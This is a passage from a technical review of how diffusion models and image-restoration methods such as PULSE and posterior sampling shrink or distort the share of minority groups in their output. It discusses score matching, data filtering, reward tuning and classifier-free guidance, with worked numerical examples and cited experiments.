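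Dennehy and colleagues address the question more directly by asking at which noise levels the score depends on a group's share. At low noise it barely does. In the two-value example at σ = 1, the posterior mean for a noisy value of −2 is −1.97 if the rare value has a 5% share and −2.00 if it has a 50% share. At σ = 4, the same shares give 1.68 and −0.49. The model therefore has to learn the proportions at noise levels where the groups overlap, which is where Um and colleagues found the denoiser biased.

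For a mixture of two bell-curve clusters, Dennehy and colleagues prove that the squared error in a group's share is at most a constant times the score-matching loss. The constant does not depend on the number of dimensions, and it is about three in one case they computed with well-separated clusters. This result is more reassuring than a general bound because it applies to the shares themselves. However, it assumes that the learned score is that of a mixture of the same two clusters, possibly with different weights. Like the other bounds, it limits only the absolute error.

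They also tested the idea on handwritten digits, with 40% ones and 60% eights. With an ordinary noise schedule, the share of ones in the output had a relative error of at most 1%. When they changed the schedule so that the sampler spent little time at the informative noise levels, the error rose to 31%. The digits still looked about as good as before, so good image quality doesn't prove that the proportions are right.

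Real models do get proportions wrong, but not always in the direction that a majority bias would predict. CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of images in each of its ten classes, so each class should make up 10% of a model's output. When Khilar sampled an early diffusion model trained on it, frogs made up 19% of the output and dogs and ships about 6% each. A preference for the larger group cannot have produced this skew, because no class is larger than another. Part of such a skew can come from the sampler's settings and part from what the network failed to learn.

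### What survives of the argument

One-step estimates do favour the majority, and this matters when a program uses the posterior mean as its final answer instead of as a step in a longer sampling process. The bias also helps identify rare images, which tend to differ more from their one-step estimates than common images do. Um and colleagues base their minority score on this difference.

The scarcity that Um and colleagues try to reduce is also real, but it is proportional to the scarcity in the data. If a feature appears in 5% of the training data and the model is exact, a user who asks for four images will see no example of it 81% of the time, and one who asks for twenty will see none 36% of the time. Collecting 100 bald faces from an exact model of CelebA would require generating about 5,000 images and picking out the bald ones.

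## Restoring blurred faces with a best guess or a random draw

Many sharp images look the same once blurred, so a program that sharpens a blurred photograph has to choose among them. It can return a single best estimate, which favours the majority just as a one-step denoiser does, or it can draw one of the candidates at random, giving each its correct probability. The problem became widely known in June 2020, when a program called PULSE turned a pixelated portrait of Barack Obama into a white man.

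### How PULSE works

Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020) designed *PULSE* to avoid the smooth, featureless faces that earlier programs produced. Those programs learned to minimise the average squared difference from the true sharp image. The output that minimises this difference is the posterior mean, a blurry average of the faces that fit the input.

PULSE looks for one realistic face that fits. It uses StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network from NVIDIA that turns a list of random numbers z into a face G(z). The search starts from a random z and changes it in 100 small steps to reduce the mismatch

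‖D(G(z)) − y‖

where y is the blurred input and D shrinks the generated face to the same size. PULSE keeps z on the surface of a sphere, close to where StyleGAN's random inputs normally lie, so that the result looks like a real face. It can enlarge an image from 16 by 16 pixels to 1024 by 1024, which means inventing about 4,000 pixels for each one in the input. Menon and colleagues show several quite different faces that all shrink to the same input, and they warn that PULSE cannot identify anyone.

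### The dispute over data and algorithm

The Obama image appeared after someone put an easy-to-run version of the code online. Pictures of the actress Lucy Liu and the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also came out looking white, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can’t)* (2020). Sachit Menon, who is Indian, said in The Register's *Once again, racial biases show up in AI image databases* (2020) that PULSE had often made him look white too. The team missed the problem because they tested PULSE on celebrity photographs, about 90% of which show white people.

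Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". Timnit Gebru, a researcher on algorithmic bias, objected that biased datasets do not explain all the harms of machine learning. LeCun replied that he meant only this case, where the bias clearly came from the data, as Andrey Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient. The artist Mario Klingemann instead blamed PULSE's search. He used the same StyleGAN with different starting points and got more non-white faces from the same picture of Obama.

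Menon and colleagues added their own investigation to the paper. They cited an earlier finding that 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces are white and 10.1% Black. Changing the radius of the sphere made no apparent difference, and neither did many random restarts, which conflicts with Klingemann's result. PULSE found a matching face for 79.2% of Black faces, 83.4% of white faces and 90.2% of Latino faces, but they judged these differences too small to be the main cause of the bias. They concluded that it came from StyleGAN. But they gave no numbers for the restarts, and Klingemann posted only a few pictures, so neither side had strong evidence.

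### A controlled test on cats and dogs

Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, varied the data and the algorithm separately. They trained a newer version of StyleGAN on pet photographs of which 20%, 50% or 80% showed cats. They then shrank test photographs, mixed in the same proportions, and restored them with PULSE and with posterior sampling, which draws a random image from the distribution of sharp images given the blurred one. To approximate this draw, they used Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves a candidate toward higher posterior density and adds fresh noise, much as a stochastic diffusion sampler does. A classifier counted the animals that came back as the wrong species. For inputs of 8 by 8 pixels, the errors were:

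| Cats in the training data | Method | Errors on cats | Errors on dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | PULSE | 101 of 125 | 10 of 500 |
| 20% | Posterior sampling | 70 of 125 | 59 of 500 |
| 50% | PULSE | 160 of 500 | 179 of 500 |
| 50% | Posterior sampling | 119 of 500 | 146 of 500 |
| 80% | PULSE | 1 of 500 | 123 of 125 |
| 80% | Posterior sampling | 71 of 500 | 94 of 125 |

With balanced data, PULSE made similar numbers of errors on cats and dogs. When cats made up 20% of the data, they made up only 5% of PULSE's output, compared with 18% for posterior sampling with the same generator. So PULSE's search amplified an imbalance that was already in the data. The same was probably true of the Obama picture, although Jalal and colleagues didn't run this experiment on race.

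They also explain why a best guess amplifies an imbalance. Suppose that 80% of the animals are dogs, and that no blurred image is more than twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. Then even the most cat-like image shows a dog with probability at least

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 · 2) = 2/3

A program that maximises its chance of getting the species right will therefore always return a dog. PULSE accepts any face that fits, so it does not compute the most probable image, but it can come close in practice. When Jalal and colleagues shrank the 625 photographs to a single pixel each, PULSE with the 80% cat generator returned a cat for every one.

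### What would count as a fair restoration

Jalal and colleagues propose several definitions of fairness. Write x for the true image, y for its blurred version and x̂ for the restored image. Representation demographic parity requires that

P(x̂ in group | x in group)

be the same for every group, so that women, for example, stay women as often as men stay men. Proportional representation requires only that each group have the same share of the output as of the input. Conditional proportional representation requires this for each blurred image separately:

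P(x̂ in group | y) = P(x in group | y)

If a given blurred image comes from a Black person 30% of the time, the program should return a Black face for it 30% of the time. A program that always gives the same output for the same input can't do this, unless the blurred image could only have come from one group.

Posterior sampling meets the conditional standard by construction, and averaging over all blurred images then gives proportional representation. It also makes errors symmetric, so the number of Black people restored as white equals, on average, the number of white people restored as Black. This is because, for a given blurred image y, the true image and the restored one are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

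Posterior sampling does all this without a list of groups. Jalal and colleagues call such methods "obliviously" fair, and they value this property because racial categories are contested. They prove that only posterior sampling achieves conditional proportional representation for every possible grouping, because a method that gives every set of images its correct probability must be sampling from the posterior.

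Representation demographic parity requires a program to restore faces as the correct group equally often for every group. Only perfect reconstruction satisfies this for every way of grouping people. Suppose a program sometimes restores South Asian faces as East Asian and the reverse. These are errors if the two groups are separate, but successes if "Asian" is a single group. Merging the groups raises the Asian success rate but leaves the white rate unchanged, so the two rates can't be equal under both groupings.

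Parity also conflicts with proportional representation whenever one group makes up more than half of the population and the blur can hide who belongs to it. If the program restores photos of 80 dogs and 20 cats and gets a quarter of each wrong, it turns 20 dogs into cats and 5 cats into dogs, which leaves 65 dogs and 35 cats.

### Correct totals and wrong individuals

The two-value example puts numbers on these conflicts. Let the noisy value stand for the blurred photograph, again with σ = 4. For a noisy value of exactly −2, a best guess always returns +2, while a random draw returns −2 in 8% of cases. In fact, the best guess is −2 only for noisy values below about −11.8, which almost never occur. For 1,000 clean values, the average results are:

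| Method | Errors on the 50 values of −2 | Errors on the 950 values of +2 | Values of −2 in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 50 | 0 | fewer than 1 |
| Random draw | 44 | 44 | 50 |
| Random draw that treats −2 and +2 as equally common | 20 | 378 | 408 |

The random draw produces the right number of minority values overall, but it restores nearly nine in ten true minority values incorrectly, compared with one in twenty majority values. It also makes 88 errors, compared with 50 for the best guess. Jalal and colleagues acknowledge that when two groups have equal numbers of errors, the minority always has the higher error rate. In their test on images of cats and dogs, 20% of which were cats, posterior sampling got 56% of the cats and 12% of the dogs wrong.

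The experiment on faces followed the same pattern. Of 10 children with glasses, 5 were restored as children with glasses, while 282 of 301 adults without glasses were restored as adults without glasses. The output contained 8 children with glasses in total, close to the original 10, though a group of 10 is too small to conclude much from.

They argue that one advantage of randomness is that dissatisfied users can rerun the program until the result represents them. Someone whose noisy value was −2 would need nine attempts for a better-than-even chance of getting −2 back. Rerunning doesn't help someone restoring a stranger's photograph, because they don't know what the original looked like.

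Posterior sampling can achieve representation demographic parity if the groups are reweighted, as in the last row of the table. Jalal and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for any fixed division into groups. With two groups, the weights are equal. Both error rates are then 40%, but −2 rises from 5% of the input to 41% of the output, and there are more than four times as many errors in total as with the plain draw. The developer also has to choose the groups in advance. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) applies a related idea to medical scans, fine-tuning the reconstruction model on examples sampled equally from every combination of subgroups.

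### Quality within each group

A restored face can belong to the right group and still be a poor restoration. Ohayon, Elad and Michaeli (2024), in *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration*, imagine a program that returns varied, realistic cats for blurred cats but the same dog for every blurred dog. If the blur never hides the species, this program satisfies both representation demographic parity and conditional proportional representation for the groups "cats" and "dogs". It would fail conditional proportional representation if "terriers" were also a group, so it does not satisfy the oblivious version, which must hold for any choice of groups. That version is hard to check because doing so requires knowing the true posterior.

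Ohayon and colleagues propose a group perceptual index, the statistical distance between a group's real images and its restored images. A restorer is perceptually fair if this distance is the same for every group. It could meet that standard by restoring every group's images equally badly, so the size of the distances also matters.

They prove that no restorer can reduce the distance to zero for both of two groups if blurring makes the groups overlap more than they did originally. They also prove that when there are two groups and the restored images as a whole have the same distribution as the real ones, as they do under exact posterior sampling, each group's total variation distance is inversely proportional to its share. In the two-value example, the distance is 0.89 for the minority and 0.047 for the majority, a ratio of 19 to 1. Exact posterior sampling is therefore unfair to the minority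 by this standard whenever the blur causes any confusion between the groups.

To test real restorers, Ohayon and colleagues used an image generator to turn celebrity photographs into four matched sets of 1,356 faces: young Asian, young non-Asian, old Asian and old non-Asian. They shrank the faces by factors of 4 to 32 and restored them with eleven methods, including the diffusion-based DPS, DDRM, DDNM+, PiGDM and DiffBIR. Young non-Asian faces fared best overall. Old Asian and old non-Asian faces stayed in their group about equally often, so they scored about equally on parity, but the group perceptual index was clearly worse for old Asian faces. A separate check confirmed that the restorers preserved ethnicity less well for old Asian faces.

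The result depends partly on which image features are used to measure it. Old Asian faces came out worse with features from a classifier trained to recognise age and ethnicity, but better with features from Inception, a standard general-purpose network. The faces were also synthetic, and the prompts for the old groups asked for a "120 years old human".

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* trained restorers on data with a realistic racial skew.

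None of the methods in this 2024 benchmark gave results that were both statistically fair and diverse, and the skew affected some methods more than others.

### Diffusion restorers that act like best guesses

A diffusion model would seem well suited to posterior sampling, since it already draws images at random. To restore a photograph, the sampler has to add a term to the score that pulls the image toward the blurred input:

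∇ log p(xₜ | y) = ∇ log p(xₜ) + ∇ log p(y | xₜ)

The network supplies the first term on the right. The second term depends on every clean image that could have produced xₜ, so computing it exactly is impractical. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) approximates it by checking how well the posterior mean alone fits the input. *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) describes four families of methods, only one of which approaches exact sampling, and that one requires more computation.

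The approximations can remove most of the randomness. *Unbiased Diffusion Variational Inversion via Principled Posterior Matching* (2026) masked part of each face and had several methods fill it in repeatedly. DPS and another method, RED-Diff, produced nearly identical faces each time, although many different faces would have fitted the visible part. The evidence is a few pictures in a paper that promotes a competing method. If the pattern is general, a restorer described as a sampler can still behave much like one that returns a best guess, with the same risk to minority features.

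Standard tests would not reveal this. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that InverseBench, a broad benchmark of diffusion restorers, measures how close each output is to the original, not whether repeated outputs follow the true posterior. In the two-value example, the best guess would score higher on such a test than the random draw because it makes fewer errors.

Diffusion models can also change a person's apparent race when the input is a clear photograph, where missing detail can't explain the error as it can for a face of 16 by 16 pixels. *FLUID* (2025), a method for anonymizing faces, sometimes shifted minority faces toward stereotypically white features, which the paper attributes to the celebrity photographs its diffusion model was trained on. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) measured such changes in three image editors. FLUX changed the race of 16.7% of Black subjects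 and 18.5% of Indian subjects, but only 1.3% of white subjects. The other two editors, Step1X and Qwen, also changed the race of white subjects least often.

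## How filtering, imperfect training and later tuning lose rare cases

If a diffusion model learned the exact score, each group would make up the same share of its output as of its training data. In practice, developers filter the data before training, train a network of limited capacity on a limited number of images, and often tune the model afterwards to please users or run faster. Each step can reduce a rare group's share of the output, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

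### Filtering the training data

A filter changes a group's share whenever it removes that group's images at a different rate from the rest. If a group has share s, and the filter keeps a fraction k of its images and a fraction m of all others, the new share is

s·k / (s·k + (1 − s)·m)

Suppose that women appear in 40% of a collection's pictures of people. A filter that removes 30% of the pictures with women and 10% of the others lowers that share to 34%. This can happen even if the filter has no rule about gender. Women may appear more often in the kind of picture it targets, or it may more often mistake harmless pictures of women for that kind. OpenAI reported a similar effect in 2022, when filtering out explicit content lowered the share of women in the training data for DALL·E 2.

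A developer can restore the original shares by giving more weight to the remaining images of the group that lost a larger share, in this example 1/0.7 for pictures of women and 1/0.9 for the others. But weighting cannot restore a rare kind of image that the filter removed completely.

Filtering also makes it harder to tell which stage amplified a bias. If a filter lowers the share of women in the training data, a model that copies the filtered data perfectly shows no amplification relative to that data. Compared with the original collection, the same model under-produces women, and the shortfall looks like a fault of training even though the filter caused it.

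### The small penalty for shrinking a group

As the forward KL figures showed, likelihood training only weakly discourages under-production. Suppose that a mode holds 1% of the data, and that a model is perfect except that it gives this mode only 0.1%. Its expected log-likelihood falls by

0.01 · ln(0.01 / 0.001) + 0.99 · ln(0.99 / 0.999) ≈ 0.014 nats

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Each image in the rare mode becomes ten times less likely, a loss of 2.3 nats, while every other image gains 0.009 nats.

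Researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per pixel value, to two decimal places. For a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, a change of 0.01 is about 21 nats per image. That is roughly 1,500 times the likelihood penalty for losing nine-tenths of the rare mode, so the loss would not show up in the reported figure. A network with limited capacity can gain far more likelihood by slightly improving the texture in every image than by correcting the rare mode's share.

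### Few examples to learn from

The network also has few rare images to learn from, and its average error can be low even when it fits them poorly. If the squared error on a group that makes up 1% of the images is ten times the error on the rest, that group raises the overall average by only 9%.

In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) say that the model's distribution often approximates the data poorly in sparse regions. When they pushed a model hard toward these regions, the images became unrealistic, and they had to add a second term to keep them close to real ones. The poor fit only partly explains this, because a strong enough push can make any model produce unrealistic images.

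*Learning deep kernels for exponential family densities* (2018) considers a kernel-based model, simpler than a diffusion model, trained by score matching on data with completely separate components. The model fits each component as if it were the only one, except that the penalty on complexity weighs more heavily on smaller components. Its fit to a small group is therefore smoother and less detailed.

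A model can fit sparse regions of its data poorly without producing too few images from them. Sehwag and colleagues estimated density from a classifier's internal features and found that ordinary samples from a diffusion model had a density distribution "very similar to real data". They attribute the scarcity of low-density images to the model imitating its data. This is evidence against the model making images that are rare within a class even rarer, but they didn't measure the share of any social group.

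### Where the network can learn a group's share

Score matching has a weakness that affects group shares in particular. Suppose that the data have two well-separated modes, with density π·p₁(x) + (1 − π)·p₂(x). Near the first mode the second contributes almost nothing, so

log p(x) ≈ log π + log p₁(x)

The score is the gradient of this expression. The gradient of the constant log π is zero, so the score near the mode is the same whether the mode holds 1% of the data or 50%. The score depends on π only between the modes, where almost no training images lie.

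*Learning deep kernels* pointed out this problem for separate components, and Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020) proved it for a pair of bell curves in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*. In one of their examples, the data are split evenly between the two curves, but the model puts 0.1% of its probability on one of them. Even so, half the average squared difference between the data's score and the model's score is only 0.00000076.

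*When Scores Learn Geometry* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) finds that at a low noise level σ, the score contains much stronger information about where realistic images lie than about how probability is distributed among them. The difference is a factor of order 1/σ², which is 10,000 when σ is 0.01. A network can therefore be accurate enough to produce realistic images while still getting their proportions wrong. This fits a result from Dennehy and colleagues, in which handwritten digits still looked good when the share of ones was off by 31%.

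Diffusion models escape complete blindness because their training also covers noise levels at which the modes overlap. Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, calculated when an image commits to a class. Much as in Khilar's restarts, they imagine pausing generation at time t and finishing two copies of the image with independent noise. With two equal classes, the copies end up in the same class half of the time if the pause comes very early, and always if it comes at the end. The change happens around the time when

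Λ · e^(−2t) = 1

Here Λ is the variance of the data along the direction in which they vary most, and e^(−t) is the fraction of the image's original strength that remains under the noise. At this point the difference between the classes is about as strong as the noise. For two equal bell-curve clusters in d dimensions, with a typical separation, this happens when the image has fallen to about 1/√d of its original strength, or 1.8% for an image with 3,072 pixel values.

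A very small class can become detectable later in denoising. In *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics*, Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues (2026) study a simplified network whose first layer stays random while training adjusts only the last. The network can detect a class with share b once e^(−2t)·d·b is roughly 1, where d is the number of pixel values and e^(−t) is the fraction of the image's original strength that remains. With 3,072 pixel values, a class that makes up 1.8% of the data becomes detectable when the image reaches about 13% of its original strength, while a large class needs only about 1.8% of that strength. A learned score has to be accurate at these noise levels to give the small class its correct share.

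Researchers differ on how far noise solves the problem. According to *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026), blindness may persist because the training loss averages over noise levels, and the modes remain separate at many of them. Dennehy and colleagues are more optimistic, proving that for two-component mixtures, the score at a noise level where the components overlap can give a more accurate estimate of their shares than the score of the clean data.

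These positions are compatible because the loss contains information about the share, but that information may have little effect on training. Dennehy and colleagues also find that if the informative noise levels occupy only a small fraction of the schedule, the loss becomes less sensitive to the share in roughly the same proportion. Even in their favourable case, where the squared error in a share is at most about three times the loss, their guarantee rules out the disappearance of a 1% group only if the loss is below about 0.00003.

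### What a network learns first

Networks learn some features sooner than others, so when a developer stops training can affect what the model produces. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, worked out the order exactly for a linear denoiser, which estimates the clean image by multiplying the noisy one by a matrix and adding a constant. They split the data into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, and found that the training time needed to reproduce a component is roughly inversely proportional to its variance. The model therefore learns broad shapes early because they have high variance, while a fine detail with a tenth of the variance takes about ten times as long.

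The same law suggests a delay for rare features. Suppose that a feature adds a fixed pattern of size Δ to a share π of the images. It then contributes variance

π(1 − π) · Δ²

which is 0.25 Δ² for a feature in half of the images and 0.0099 Δ² for one in 1% of them. If the pattern forms a principal component of its own, the model would need about 25 times as long to learn the rare version. A large rare feature, such as a wide hat, could still come before a small common one.

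This delay probably doesn't carry over directly to image generators. Wang and Pehlevan confirmed their law in deep fully connected networks, but convolutional U-Nets, a standard design for diffusion models, learned many components at almost the same time. A linear denoiser also depends only on the mean and covariance of the data, so it cannot represent separate groups.

In Nicoletti and colleagues' theory, the variety within a class has the largest effect on when the network learns it and when it later memorises it. More varied classes reach both stages sooner. A class's share of the data has a smaller effect, but a strong imbalance can reverse the order. When a class is scarce, the network reaches its best performance on new images of that class later and starts to memorise the training images earlier, which can leave a shorter period in which to stop training. Changing the proportions in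 the data to bring two classes' learning times closer together moves their memorisation times further apart.

They tested the predictions about memorisation on Fashion MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. They trained each U-Net on 8,000 images of sneakers and one other type of item, with sneakers making up 25%, 50% or 75%. They generated images at 32 points in training and counted an image as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The gap between when the two classes were memorised generally followed the theory. More varied items tended to reach the memorisation threshold further ahead of sneakers, and giving those items a larger share of the data generally reduced their lead. This supports the claim that scarcity speeds up memorisation. It doesn't show that a real network learns rare classes late or produces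 too few of them, and a class with a 25% share is not very rare.

### Copies of the rare images

In long-tailed datasets, a few classes have many images and many classes have few. Chen, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Can Contrastive Learning Improve Class-Imbalanced Diffusion Model?*, found that a standard diffusion model trained on such data generated similar or even repeated images for the rare classes, close to the few training examples. Their models take a class label as input, so the user can generate rare classes as often as they like, but the images are less varied.

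The paper's remedy adds two terms to the loss. One pushes apart the network's internal representations of different images. The other acts mainly at high noise and pulls the prediction made with a class label toward the prediction made without one, so that the model can use coarse shapes learned from common classes when it generates rare ones. The paper reports more varied images of rare classes on long-tailed versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNet and three other datasets. An earlier method, CBDM (2023), instead pulls the model's noise estimates toward those of a second model trained with labels spread evenly over the classes. Rare classes improve with these changes to training, which suggests that the lost variety is partly a training failure and not just an unavoidable result of having few images.

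Class size is not the only cause of copying. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a criterion for single images. It uses the expected number of training images in a ball of fixed size around a point, which is the probability inside the ball multiplied by the number of training images. In the limit of many dimensions, the model memorises where this expected number is far below one and generalises where it is far above one.

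Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and found, as predicted, that the models copied isolated images more often than images with close neighbours. They copied trucks and cars more than planes and ships, although all four classes are the same size. Pictures of planes and ships resemble one another more, probably because of their blue backgrounds. On CelebA, the models copied faces with hats more than faces without, because the pictures with hats vary more. By this criterion, a model would copy the varied holiday snapshots in the earlier example before the passport photographs, even though there are fewer passport photographs.

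Copying also became less common as the training set grew. This may explain why Sehwag and colleagues found no signs of memorisation in low-density regions. They trained their models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million images, whereas Merger and Goldt saw the strongest effect with only 1,000.

Memorisation and under-production are different failures. A model that reproduced every training image equally often would create nothing new, but each group's share of the output would match its share of the training data. The shares would change only if the model copied some images more often than others.

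### Face models trained on known mixtures

The most direct evidence of amplification without prompts comes from Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*. They trained one diffusion model on FFHQ, which contains 70,000 faces from Flickr, and another on the 28,760 faces labelled Black or White in the FairFace dataset. From each model, they generated as many faces as it had trained on, then labelled the generated faces with classifiers.

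| Training set | Group | Share of training data | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | Women | 55.3% | 58% |
| FairFace, Black and White faces | White people | 57.5% | 66% |
| FairFace, Black and White faces | Men | 51.4% | 54% |

The larger group grew in every case. Black faces fell from 42.5% to 34%, losing a fifth of their share. With so many images, random sampling could account for well under one percentage point of that drop. The race classifier was right 97% of the time on real faces, so unless generated faces are harder to classify, its errors could explain only about three points, even if they all went in one direction. Perera and Patel also describe a decline in faces over 50, but the age percentages they print for the generated faces are identical to those of the training data.

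In a second experiment, they trained models on balanced subsets of 300 to 10,000 faces. With equal numbers of men and women from FFHQ, the output leaned toward women at 300 and 10,000 faces and toward men at 1,000, and was closer to even at 700 and 5,000. With equal numbers of Black and White faces, it leaned strongly toward White faces, most of all at 5,000 and 10,000. As with the skewed CIFAR-10 classes, a preference for the larger group can't explain this. Generative adversarial networks trained on the same subsets kept the racial balance.

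The diffusion model's skewed output may be weak evidence of how a well-trained one would behave, because the model clearly fit its data poorly. When trained on 10,000 racially balanced faces, it had a Fréchet Inception distance (lower is better) of about 97 for White faces and 89 for Black faces, compared with about 18 and 17 for the adversarial network. Perera and Patel suggest that variation in lighting, hair and makeup made a balanced result harder to learn. They also found that models trained on few faces copied some faces more often than others, which would shift the racial shares toward the groups those faces belonged to.

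Other unconditional models have shown much smaller changes. Zhang and colleagues, for example, measured an average change of 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes on CelebA. Imperfect training can produce large errors in group shares, but it has not been shown to shrink the smaller group consistently or by a predictable amount.

### Tuning for preferences and speed

After training, developers often tune a model with a reward, which is a score meant to predict which images people will prefer. To keep the tuned model p close to the original model p₀, they commonly add a KL penalty and maximise

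average reward − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution has the density

p(x) ∝ p₀(x) · exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for image x. Suppose that every image with some rare feature scores lower than the others by an amount δ. Tuning then multiplies the odds of that feature by e^(−δ/β). If δ is 2.3 times β, a feature that appeared in 1% of the original model's images appears in 0.1% of the tuned model's.

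The KL penalty does little to prevent this because it is a reverse KL divergence, in which images that the model no longer produces hardly count. Cutting the feature from 1% to 0.1% adds only 0.007 to the divergence, and removing it completely adds 0.010. A small difference in reward can therefore eliminate a rare feature even though the two models are almost identical by this measure. This can happen even if the reward doesn't refer to any social group, as long as people tend to prefer the more familiar kind of picture or the program that predicts their choices tends to score it higher.

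Tuning can narrow or widen a model's output, depending on the reward. Kim and colleagues reward rare images instead of popular ones. Their program generates a group of images from the same prompt, adds heavy noise to each, reconstructs it in one step, and scores the original by its distance from the reconstruction. It then makes the model more likely to generate the images that scored above the group's average. They update only the first 40% of the denoising steps, where the coarse structure forms, and use a KL penalty to keep the images realistic. They report accuracy gains of up to 3.8% when the tuned model is used as an image classifier. This suggests that the model represents rare images better, but it doesn't show how often the model generates them in ordinary use.

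Distillation can also lose rare cases. The developer trains a "student" model to produce in one or a few steps what the original "teacher" model produces in many. The effect on rare cases depends on the loss function. One approach trains the student to turn each starting noise into the same image as the teacher's deterministic sampler does. If 1% of the starting noises lead the teacher to a rare mode, 1% of the training targets come from that mode. Other methods minimise a reverse KL divergence between student and teacher, so a student can omit a 1% mode for the same small penalty of 0.010. Methods that train the student against a second network also risk omitting rare modes, as generative adversarial networks do.

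These calculations show how tuning and distillation could remove rare cases, but they don't measure how often this happens in commercial systems. Measuring that would require comparing each group's share of outputs before and after each step, with the same prompts and sampler settings.

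## How guidance and sampler settings change a group's share

How often each group appears in a diffusion model's output depends on the settings used to generate images as well as on training. Whoever runs the model chooses how strongly to push images toward the prompt (called guidance), how many denoising steps to take and how much fresh noise to add during sampling. Guidance has the best-documented effect on group shares. It can shrink a group's share even when the model learned that share exactly from its training data.

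### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

Dhariwal and Nichol introduced classifier guidance in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021). Generative adversarial networks could already trade variety for better-looking images, and they wanted the same option for diffusion models. Their method needs a classifier that estimates p(c | xₜ), the probability that a noisy image xₜ belongs to class c. In its simplest form, the sampler replaces the ordinary score with

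∇ log p(xₜ) + w · ∇ log p(c | xₜ)

The added gradient points toward images that the classifier rates as more likely to belong to the class, and the guidance scale w sets the gradient's strength. At w = 0, the class has no effect on sampling. At w = 1, by Bayes' rule, the unconditional score plus the gradient equals the conditional score ∇ log p(xₜ | c), so the sampler draws from the model's unaltered distribution for that class.

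Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the separate classifier. They trained a conditional and an unconditional model together and combined their scores:

∇ log p(xₜ) + w · [∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)]

A single network can supply both the conditional and unconditional scores if training sometimes hides the label or caption. In a text-to-image system, the network runs twice at each sampling step, once with the user's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between the two scores.

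Products use guidance because images drawn at w = 1 tend to be incoherent and to stray from the prompt, even with large models. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, consider the reasons unclear. Koulischer, Handke and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models*, suggest that a model sees few training examples of any one prompt, so what it learns for that prompt is still partly the unconditional distribution. The default scale is 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4 for a version of FLUX.2, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who rewarded models for rare images.)

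### The effect on a group's odds

At each noise level, the guided score is the score of a density proportional to p(xₜ)^(1−w) · p(xₜ | c)^w. Suppose for now that the finished images follow the same formula. Suppose also that the prompt changes only how many women and men appear, not what the women or the men look like. If women have share u under the null prompt and share s under the user's prompt, the formula multiplies the density of every picture of a woman by u^(1−w) · s^w. For men the factor is (1 − u)^(1−w) · (1 − s)^w. Dividing one by the other gives

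guided odds = unconditional odds × (conditional odds / unconditional odds)^w

where the odds are the share of women divided by the share of men. If 30% of a model's "lawyer" images show women at w = 1, and the unconditional share is 50%, the odds at w = 3 are (0.3/0.7)³ = 0.079. Women then appear in about 7% of the images.

| Share for the prompt at w = 1 | Share under the null prompt | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 |
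|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| 55% | 63% | 47% | 39% | 31% |
| 70% | 63% | 76% | 81% | 86% |
| 10% | 5% | 19% | 33% | 51% |

The effect of guidance depends on how a group's share for the prompt compares with its share under the null prompt, so the common description of guidance as favouring the majority is not always accurate. In the second row, women are the majority for the prompt but fall to 31% at w = 4 because their share is even higher under the null prompt. In the last row, a group with a tenth of the images becomes the majority because its share for the prompt is double its share under the null prompt.

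In practice the prompt also changes what the people in each group look like. Kim and colleagues give a more general version, in which guidance multiplies a group's unconditional odds by the ratio of the two groups' averages of p(c | x)^w. Raising the probability to a power above 1 gives extra weight to the images that fit the prompt best. Suppose women and men are equally common under the null prompt, and a classifier gives every picture of a man a 50% probability of matching the prompt, but gives half of the pictures of women 90% and the other half 10%. Both groups average 50%, so at w = 1 the output is evenly split. At w = 3 women make up 74% of the output, because 0.9³ is much larger than 0.5³.

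Guidance can improve the match to the prompt by reducing a group's share of the images. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) prove in *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* that guidance lowers the average of 1/p(c | x) over the generated images, which is high when some images barely fit the prompt. One way to lower this average is to generate fewer images of a group with low p(c | x). Suppose a classifier gives pictures of women a 30% probability of showing a lawyer and pictures of men 70%. The average is then 2.00 when women are 30% of the output and 1.56 when they are 7%.

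### Why real samplers depart from the formula

Guidance combines the conditional and unconditional densities after noise has blurred them, which gives a different result from combining the clean densities and then adding noise. The guided scores therefore don't correspond to adding noise to any single distribution, so even exact scores are no longer guaranteed to lead to the right one.

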